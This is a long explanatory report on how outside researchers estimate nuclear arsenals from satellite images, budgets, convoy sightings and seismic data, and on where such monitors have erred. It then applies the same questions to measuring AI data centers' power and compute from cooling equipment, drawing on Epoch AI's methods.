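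The Defense Department stated in its 2025 report on China's military that more than 100 silos held missiles, about a third of the total, as Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Kristensen and colleagues looked for confirmation in several kinds of images from several companies and found no sign of widespread loading. They do not conclude that the Pentagon is wrong, because crews may have loaded missiles at night, under cover or between satellite passes. In spring 2024 the researchers saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for loading a missile. They think crews were repairing faulty lids, partly because news reports on American intelligence had described such faults.

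AI data centers pose much the same problem, because outsiders cannot tell from a building's capacity how its owner uses it. In the Chinese case, the best available answer came from a rival government, which published no evidence for it.

### How the Federation estimates an arsenal

Besides counting silos, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, although China has never published a figure and keeps most of its warheads in storage. They use government material such as statements, budgets, parades and treaty data; reports by journalists and other researchers; and commercial satellite images. They compare these sources with one another and talk privately with officials when they can.

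Researchers begin with force structure, which is how the armed forces organise and equip their units. Chinese missile bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes them easier to interpret. One brigade at Zhangye, for example, has two new garages with 12 bays each, which suggests 24 launch vehicles. China also has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Satellite images showed that the newest two have 12 launch tubes each, rather than the 16 some people had thought possible, so the fleet can carry 72 missiles.

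The researchers then decide what share of the launchers has a nuclear role and how many warheads each missile carries. Satellite images help little with either, so they rely on official statements, missile tests, missile size and judgement. The calculation below follows Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

| Weapon | Launchers | Main assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
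| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | A third have a nuclear role, with one warhead each | 100 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG mobile ICBMs | 104 | One warhead each | 104 |
| DF-31B ICBMs in the new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will assign to them | 150 |
| DF-41 mobile ICBMs | 28 | Three warheads each | 84 |
| DF-5 ICBMs in older and new silos | 23 | Five warheads on each of 12 missiles, one on each of the rest | 71 |
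| Submarine-launched missiles | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | One warhead per aircraft on average | 20 |
| Weapons not yet in service | n/a | Some warheads are ready in advance | 19 |
| Total | 867 | | 620 |

Small changes in the assumptions alter the warhead total considerably. It would fall by 56 if each DF-41 carried one warhead, and rise by 50 if half the DF-26 launchers had a nuclear role. The new silos matter most, since the total would be 470 with no warheads for them and 790 with one for every silo.

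The figure of 150 warheads for the silos depends heavily on the Pentagon. American officials say that China has more than 600 warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues write that they cannot reproduce that number from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 to the silos. They did so and openly explain why, but this means that about a quarter of the best-known independent estimate of China's arsenal comes from trying to match an American one. A third country that wanted to check Washington's claims could use the Federation's count of launchers with some confidence, but could not treat its warhead total as separate confirmation.

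Published figures can also be less independent of each other than they look. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is also widely quoted on nuclear arsenals, but SIPRI says its tables summarise the Nuclear Notebook. Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn of an echo chamber in which governments and researchers repeat one another's numbers, sometimes without the reader knowing.

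The method has passed one impressive test. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads for the American stockpile when the Obama administration declassified the real number, 5,113. This account comes from Korda, who works with Kristensen, but the official figure is public. The success is weaker evidence that the method works for China, because the United States publishes detailed budgets, releases old documents on request and had for years exchanged treaty data with Russia. Kristensen and colleagues have more confidence in their figures for the United States, Russia, Britain and France than in those for China, and less still in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

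The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues that the Federation and like-minded analysts have considerably understated China's progress in warhead design. The institute relies on a 2026 book by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born researcher at Harvard who had unusual access to information on Chinese weapons and tests. Satellite images can do little to settle the dispute because they can't show a warhead's design. Smaller warheads would affect the estimate because a missile could carry more of them.

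Governments with secret sources have also made large errors. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. Even in 2020, the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

### Watching American and British weapons

The same researchers also estimate the size of Western arsenals. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 American nuclear bombs are at bases in Europe. The United States and its NATO allies neither confirm nor deny where the bombs are, though it is widely known that Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have hosted them for decades.

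Satellites are less useful here than in the Chinese desert. The bombs lie in vaults under the floors of ordinary aircraft shelters, so satellite images can't show them. Researchers look instead for the security around them, such as a new double fence around a few shelters on a large airfield. This can show which part of a base is ready to store nuclear weapons, but not whether any are there. Counting the vaults doesn't reveal the number of bombs either, because each vault can hold up to four and many may be empty.

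Official documents fill some of the gaps. In 2023 Korda and Kristensen drew attention to an American budget request for a "surety dormitory" at Lakenheath, a British air base that the US Air Force uses. "Surety" is the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. The United States had withdrawn its nuclear bombs from Lakenheath about fifteen years earlier. In July 2025 people who follow military flights noticed a transport aircraft flying there from an American base with a large nuclear weapons store. Several analysts concluded that the bombs had returned, though neither government confirmed it. The dormitory could have been preparation for weapons that never arrived, and the aircraft could have carried something else, but together the two clues make a fairly strong case.

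Soldiers have also given information away by accident. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that American personnel had been memorising security procedures with online flashcards that anyone could read. Some of the cards identified which vaults at a Dutch air base held weapons. This was much more precise than anything researchers had learned from images, but they could not count on finding such information this way again.

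In Britain, volunteers can watch nuclear weapons being transported. The country keeps the warheads for its submarine-launched missiles at Coulport, on the west coast of Scotland, but maintains them at Burghfield, west of London. Lorries carry them between the two sites on public roads, under heavy escort. Since the 1980s, members of a network called Nukewatch have waited near the gates and along the likely routes. They recognise the vehicles, follow them by car, alert members further along the road and publish what they have seen. They use little more than cars, telephones and cameras.

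A single sighting proves only that a convoy passed, but several years of records show how often convoys run and in which direction. Researchers can use these records to judge how quickly Britain is refurbishing its warheads. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot see the cargo. Some convoys may be exercises, and the volunteers may miss others. The logs are therefore more useful for estimating activity than for estimating the stockpile.

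The British records became more useful in 2021, when the government raised its ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many were operational or deployed. Even a fairly open democracy can withdraw information that researchers rely on. But people in Britain can still stand beside a road and write down what goes past. A Chinese citizen who did that outside a missile base would risk prison, so outsiders who watch China depend much more on satellites.

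### Estimates after New START

The United States and Russia used to give each other far better information than any outsider could collect. The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The two exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it.

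This system broke down well before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the data exchanges in February 2023, and the United States then stopped sending its own data.

Outside researchers can replace part of the lost monitoring by counting launchers, because silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and either stay in place or return to known locations. They cannot see how many warheads each missile carries, and this number could now change the most. The United States and Russia had both put fewer warheads on some missiles than the missiles can carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could raise the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, and could realistically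 add another 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Both could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. If both countries added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double without new silos.

Such an increase would take time and leave some traces. American submarines would have to return to port one after another, and loading bombers would require unusual activity at storage sites. An outsider might notice these signs and suspect that numbers were rising, but would struggle to tell by how much. The Federation's estimates of Russian and American launchers are still quite good, but its warhead estimates will become less certain as the last treaty data get older.

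Governments face a milder version of the same problem. Without inspections, American officials could judge only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, as warning that intelligence estimates will become less precise. Korda and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed an agreement that countries could verify with satellites alone. It would cover missile launchers and heavy bombers, which satellites can find and count.

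Satellite images can still reveal new Russian deployments. In 2024 Eveleth, by then at the American research organisation CNA, used Planet images to identify what appears to be a launch site for the Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Busting the Burevestnik*, a podcast episode with Lewis and Eveleth, places the site about 300 miles north of Moscow, beside one of Russia's national nuclear weapons stores. This location was part of the evidence, because the missile would need nuclear warheads close by. As at Yumen, however, Eveleth had found an apparent missile site but had not seen the missile there.

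Official data are unlikely to return soon. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to talk about nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

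## How often have independent monitors been wrong, and whom do they overlook?

As official data on nuclear forces become scarcer, mistakes by outside researchers will be harder to catch. Some earlier mistakes are well known, as are several cases where outsiders caught a government's mistake. But nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because that would require a full list of monitors' claims and the truth about each one, which may never be known for secret weapons.

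### Three thousand Chinese warheads

After an earthquake in Sichuan province in 2008, Chinese news media reported that thousands of radiation technicians were rushing to the area. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, served on a Pentagon agency's committee, and its chairman asked him to find out why. Karber recruited about two dozen students at Georgetown University, where he taught. The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* describes their three years of work with Google Earth, blogs, military journals, a restricted Chinese army manual and two semi-fictional television series about missile troops.

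The students were studying the tunnels where China hides its missiles. Karber argued in 2011, based on the number of tunnels and the growing number of missiles, that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Other estimates ranged from 80 to 400.

The tunnels were real, and the Chinese military had acknowledged them in 2009. But the tunnels may have been empty, and China lacked the material for 3,000 warheads. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9–12 tonnes of plutonium (3–4 kilograms each) and 45–75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. China had about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium left after its nuclear tests, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. Kristensen put the actual number at about 240, because governments keep some material in reserve and China had only about 180 missiles and aircraft to deliver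 warheads.

Kristensen also found that the students had misread satellite images of a valley near Kunming, which they identified as a base for DF-31 missiles. He laid a picture of the missile's launch vehicle over the image and showed that the roads and supposed tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. The site looked more like an ammunition depot.

The high warhead numbers seemed to come from several Chinese sources, but probably came from one old American estimate. Karber had cited Chinese bloggers as if they had access to secret Chinese figures. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, traced the bloggers' numbers in *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011) to a 1995 article in an anti-Communist Hong Kong magazine. The article's pseudonymous author had apparently borrowed from a 1986 article by an American naval officer, much of which was wrong.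 In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Lewis adds that participants in an internet discussion group had garbled the Hong Kong article, and that one of them had mistaken it for a leaked army document.

By then the study had prompted a congressional hearing. Karber told the press that he had no idea how many warheads China really had, but most headlines gave the number. According to Lewis, Karber later replaced the total of 2,350 warheads in his slides with annual production figures from the same source. Lewis was openly scornful of Karber and hardly neutral, but Kulacki posted the 1986 article and a translation of the Hong Kong one so that readers could compare them.

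The critics were right about 2011 but worse at predicting what came next. Kristensen wrote that no vast expansion was in sight, relying partly on an American intelligence judgement that China had enough material for its immediate needs. His group now estimates that China has about 620 warheads.

### A cotton mill in Syria

The suspicion about al-Hasakah, in north-eastern Syria, came from officials. In November 2011 the Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had noticed a large industrial complex there. It closely resembled a uranium enrichment plant that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had designed for Libya. Both designs had a large building with three smaller ones around it and similar covered parking, according to the story, which Lincoln Daily News (2011) also carried. The investigators had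 seen no evidence that anyone had ever installed enrichment equipment at the site, which now appeared to be a cotton mill.

Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) recounts how outsiders quickly settled the matter. Lewis had posted the mill's website on his blog. After a reader challenged him to look into it, the German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger read the makers' names on the machines in the website's photographs and started making phone calls. He soon reached Jürgen Grobe, the East German engineer who had supervised construction from 1981 to 1984. Grobe even explained that the three warehouses differed in size because one held raw cotton, one raw polyester and one the finished product.

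Lewis then found a Landsat image from May 1984, blurry but good enough to show the main building. Khan made his first known offer to a foreign customer, Libya, in January 1984, when the mill was nearly finished, so the mill could not have been a copy of his design.

Lewis was glad the press had published the allegation, because it had already been circulating privately among officials, where it could influence policy without anyone checking it. Syria was hiding a nuclear reactor, but at another site, Deir Ezzor. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report* states that IAEA inspectors have since confirmed this.

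### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

Seismologists have often had to judge whether a nuclear explosion caused a tremor near a test site. On 1 August 1986, during the Soviet pause in nuclear testing, stations recorded a suspicious event near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists later concluded that it was an earthquake.

A smaller event on 16 August 1997 caused a diplomatic dispute. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, 1997) explains that the prototype data centre for the new test-ban treaty initially thought that the event might have happened on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's. The United States raised the matter with Moscow. Kudrik (1997) reported that a Pentagon official told The Washington Times the event had "explosive characteristics", and that Russia replied that it was observing its moratorium.

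Other seismologists then worked out where the event had happened. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compressional waves (P) and slower shear waves (S). The delay between their arrivals, Δt, gives the distance to the source:

D = Δt / (1/v_S − 1/v_P),

where v_S and v_P are the speeds of the two waves. At typical speeds of 4.5 and 8 kilometres a second, each extra second of delay means about 10 kilometres more distance. A station in northern Finland had recorded earlier nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, and the delay for the new event put it at least 80 kilometres further east. Data from a second station placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The relative strength of its P and S waves also matched earthquakes in the region and differed clearly from past nuclear explosions.

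By October, British, Norwegian and French officials and many American ones agreed that the CIA had put the event in the wrong place, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, stresses in *Testing the CTB Regime* that seismologists using open data had nearly reached a consensus while the CIA was still insisting that a nuclear explosion was possible.

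In November the CIA reported that an expert panel had concluded the event was not nuclear, although the panel could not say with certainty that it was an earthquake. But the panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. Outside seismologists had corrected the accusation but could not see what was happening in the tunnels.

#### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

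On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that he also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

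The test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. It added that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement in rejecting the charge, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details of a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were too weak for it to judge the cause with confidence. The two statements do not conflict,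 but people could easily have read the first as clearing China.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also examined the signal. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes if the event was an explosion, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute. JIIA also notes that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The two positions are about 60 kilometres apart, although locations based on such weak signals may be far off.

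Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the CTBTO network's data for signals with the same shape as those of 76 past events in the region. This technique can detect signals about a tenth as strong as the weakest the usual methods can. It produced 30 apparent events, including 12 on 22 June, where the network's reviewed catalogue had only one. Faint signals are therefore not unusual in this region, and Kitov thinks mining and other industry caused most of the 30 events, because most occurred during working hours and near places with known activity.

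In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels at the test site from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledged that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site, or in those tunnels without leaving visible traces.

Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) takes the American charge more seriously but agrees that the evidence is inconclusive. Rombach suggests that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. American officials estimate the apparent size at 10 tonnes. Since a cavity in rock can muffle a blast by a factor of 20 to 40, he calculates a true size of at least 200 to 400 tonnes, too large for the experiments the treaty permits. But this calculation assumes that China muffled the explosion, so it can't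 be evidence that China tested a nuclear weapon. Without a cavity, the event was equivalent to only about 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives could produce.

The treaty provides for further checks that might resolve such disputes, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. Nine more countries would have to ratify it first, including the United States and China.

### Why monitors make mistakes

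In Syria and the Arctic, investigators had good reasons to expect what they thought they saw. The IAEA was looking for another of Khan's customers and already had the plans of a Libyan plant. Lewis (2011) had suspected from the start that almost any large building in Syria would attract attention at the time. In the Arctic case, American intelligence had noticed renewed activity at the Russian test site shortly before the tremor.

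A building's close resemblance to an enrichment plant is weak evidence if analysts have looked at many buildings. If one ordinary factory in a hundred looks like an enrichment plant, a search of a region with a thousand factories and one real plant would turn up about ten false matches along with the true one. To judge a match, readers need to know how many sites the analysts examined and rejected.

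It is hard to tell how often independent monitors have been wrong, because their successful searches are more likely to reach the public than their failed ones. Monitors may therefore look more reliable than they are. An analyst who looks into a strange building and finds a warehouse has little reason to write about it. Rodgers and Bermudez did publish an inconclusive result, but they were responding to an accusation already in the news.

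Missed sites are a bigger unknown. Two teams could estimate the number by searching the same area separately and comparing their lists. If one team found 20 sites, the other found 15, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams would have found 25, so they would have missed about five. The method fails if both teams look for the same clue. For example, two teams searching China for dome shelters could agree perfectly and still miss every silo without a dome.

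### Who gets watched

Most of the groups in these cases are American or European, and so is much of their funding. Kristensen, for example, acknowledged grants from two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund, in his rebuttal of the Georgetown study. Critics can reasonably suspect that such groups watch rivals of the United States more closely than they watch the United States.

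Governments also influence where outsiders look. A Pentagon committee chairman prompted Karber's research. An early press report of an enrichment plant at al-Hasakah cited Western European intelligence agencies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). In 2026, an American accusation led researchers in several countries to examine what happened on one day at one Chinese test site. Rombach points out that similar construction is visible at the American test site in Nevada and the Russian one on Novaya Zemlya.

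There is also good evidence on the other side. Kristensen's group estimates American and British arsenals as well as Chinese ones, and British volunteers have followed their own government's warhead convoys for decades. Western scientists also rejected Karber's estimate, corrected the CIA in 1997 and declined to endorse the American charge in 2026. Kristensen's American funders paid for an article that made China look less threatening. China also draws some of the extra attention because it publishes less about its nuclear forces and has recently built more silos. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada test site, and both countries declined.

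This evidence counts more strongly against the charge of dishonesty than against the charge of selective attention. Even if every published finding about China were accurate, readers could still get a distorted picture if nobody had looked as hard at other countries. To measure the bias, researchers would have to compare the monitoring effort devoted to each country with the size and secrecy of its programme. A state that the United States and China excluded from an AI agreement would need equally thorough monitoring of both, and it should not expect groups with other priorities to provide it.

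### Working rules

Three habits would have prevented or limited these errors. Analysts should trace a number to its origin before counting it as a separate source, as Kulacki did in a Hong Kong library. They should look for different kinds of evidence, which are more useful than repeated reports. At al-Hasakah, an engineer's memory and an old satellite image were convincing together because neither depended on the other. Analysts should also check whether a claim is physically possible. A limited supply of plutonium ruled out 3,000 warheads, and a limited supply of electricity similarly limits how many chips a data center can run.

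A second analyst can examine an image without knowing what the first suspects, which helps keep expectations from biasing the result. Analysts should also say how confident they are and what they could have missed, as NORSAR did in 2026 when it declined to choose between an earthquake and an explosion. This applies to negative findings too. For example, readers need to know the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold to understand its first statement.

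Publishing the images and coordinates lets others find mistakes. Kristensen gave the exact location of the valley near Kunming, so anyone who doubted his measurements could repeat them. Corrections should be just as visible, with a date and an explanation, rather than made quietly in the slides. Rodgers and Bermudez, for instance, wrote that they had found no sign of a seismic event at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, and they cited only the CTBTO's first statement. Adding a dated note about the second statement would let readers know that the CTBTO's network had recorded two small events in the region that day.

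## How do outsiders measure an AI data center, and how many do they miss?

The data center that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, will cover more than 450 football pitches and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By comparison, the dome over a typical Chinese missile silo covered little more than half a pitch. Nobody could overlook a data center that large for long, but its owner may not disclose how much of it is running or which chips are inside, and a limit on AI compute would depend on those facts.

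To assess an AI data center from outside, Epoch AI's researchers count its cooling equipment, work out how much electricity its computers can use, and then estimate the number of chips and their combined performance. An error at any stage carries over into the next.

### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and the organisation's earlier work, according to its *Methodology*. They first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Knowing only that some of these were in Madison County, they looked through Google Earth images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking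 for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, a plain building often encloses the substation, leaving only the cables visible.

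The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) adds practical advice. Generators have no fans, which helps distinguish them from cooling units. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A nearby substation may serve another customer.

According to the same report, analysts probably could not find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Korda could look for missile fields by searching a desert for rows of domes, but data centers have no such marker and often stand among other industrial buildings. Researchers therefore depend heavily on someone mentioning a site first.

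Once they have a location, the researchers use free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Counting fans requires images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, which they buy from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. They can order a new photograph of a site if the archives have nothing recent.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that researchers often have little direct information about a site's power, so they estimate it from the cooling. They can then estimate compute and cost from the power.

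To do this, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features visible in an image: the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

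The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the most power the whole site can draw divided by the most its computing equipment can draw. Unless they have better information, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need 120 or 140 MW in total.

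Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document separately stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

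144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, but both describe the heat the towers could remove, not the electricity the chips use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. The formula above would give at least 175 MW, since the cooling overhead cannot exceed the peak PUE of 1.2. Perhaps the towers have a lot of spare capacity. The permit confirms only the researchers' measurement of the towers, not their estimate of the computing power inside.

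### From megawatts to chips

A company sometimes reveals how many chips a site has. In that case Epoch AI can work out the IT power from the chips, which is more reliable than counting fans. More often, the researchers have to go the other way:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

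Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that share a server with the AI chips. IT overhead, which the researchers set at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For servers without Nvidia chips, they multiply the chip power by 1.74 to cover both overheads. The last formula divides by the number of 8-bit operations one H100 can perform per second.

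For example, a building with 100 MW of IT power might be filled with non-Nvidia chips that draw 1,000 watts each. Including overhead, each chip needs 1,740 watts, so the building can power about 57,500 chips. If each can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly twice as many as an H100, the building holds about 116,000 H100-equivalents.

The researchers usually have to infer the type of chip from estimates of which chips the owner had acquired. They assume that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. This inference can matter more than the count of fans. Google's first and third buildings at Omaha both have 79 MW of IT power. The first added an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, and the third added about 111,000 in 2026, when Google had newer chips that do far more with the same electricity.

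Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, has 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents of compute. It assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in China, has almost the same power, but Epoch AI assumes that it uses Huawei's own Ascend chips and estimates that it has two and a half times as much compute. Researchers who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip could therefore be wrong about the compute by more than a factor of two.

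### Watching Horinger start up

Researchers can learn a lot about the Horinger site, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, even though they are unlikely to visit it. Construction began in October 2023 in three zones, only two of which later acquired enough cooling for AI computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) compares successive images to date the start of construction on each building.

| Building | Earlier observation | First sign of operation | Site's IT power | H100-equivalents |
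|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February 2025: structure complete | 11 June 2025: moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | 5 March 2026: crane overhead, no vapour | 12 May 2026: moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | 12 May 2026: work unfinished near the generators | 18 August 2026: moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |

A still satellite image can show that a fan is turning because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so the moving blades leave coloured streaks. In the image of 5 March 2026, the researchers also saw what looked like condensed water vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers, which suggested that the building was still running. At Zhangbei, some of the cooling units had snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a working unit would have melted.

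These signs give only the latest possible date for a building's start. Huawei could have switched on Building 4 at any time between early March and 12 May. An agreement that required members to declare a new site within, say, thirty days would need more frequent images. Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but not how hard the chips are working.

By August 2026 the site could perform an estimated 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This total depends partly on information from China, because Epoch AI assumes that about 76 per cent of the server racks are occupied, the rate reported for the wider Horinger development zone. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have about a third more compute than estimated.

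Forecasts for the site also depend on such information. A local government announced in September that Building 2 had passed a completion filing, so Epoch AI expects the building to start operating in December 2026. That would bring the site to 216 MW and 104,000 H100-equivalents.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably uses between about 71 and 140 MW. This is accurate enough to tell a small site from a huge one, but not to catch a minor breach of a limit. If an agreement limited each site to 500 MW, a site estimated at 700 MW would still have about a one in ten chance of complying, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions.

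There is some reason for caution about the factor of 1.4. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. The researchers have seen much smaller errors. Their model came very close in the two cases where they learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as a figure based on the number of chips. But the errors were larger before the researchers adjusted the model, partly to fit this reference data. A fairer test would use sites not used in the adjustment.

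Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes much bigger errors. When the researchers examined Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook the cooling equipment for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because their model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. If the same mistake had doubled the estimate for a smaller building, the result might have looked reasonable.

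Some buildings have no cooling equipment that the model can use. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more powerful chips into the same space.

Other evidence can reduce the uncertainty. At Abilene, the researchers had six sources for each building's total power, including direct reports, the cooling and the chips. These gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. At xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the expected capacity was 300 MW. The Federation's report also notes that one substation at the site was about the same size as another with a planned capacity of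 150 MW, which suggested that it could supply as much. The local utility's announcements supported this, although the second substation turned out to be supplying 142 MW.

Predictions are harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that five American sites would reach 1 GW of total power by July 2026, though it called Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, borderline. Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest that three have: xAI's Colossus 2, Amazon's New Carlisle and, once overhead is included, Abilene. Meta's Prometheus has 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's site has 636 MW, which would be roughly 810 and 760 MW in total at the usual overhead. The forecast for Colossus 2's compute was much closer, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents against a current estimate of 1.475 million. But all these forecasts can only be compared with Epoch AI's own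 later estimates, so an error in the method could affect both.

### Comparing images with an announcement

Outsiders can also check whether a company is telling the truth about construction, which is simpler and often cheaper than estimating compute. The Federation's report does this for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using free, public images from Google Earth and the European Union's Copernicus service.

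The builder, Khazna, announced the project in October 2024, with plans for 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. On 15 October it said work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. Khazna promised to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025. This was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

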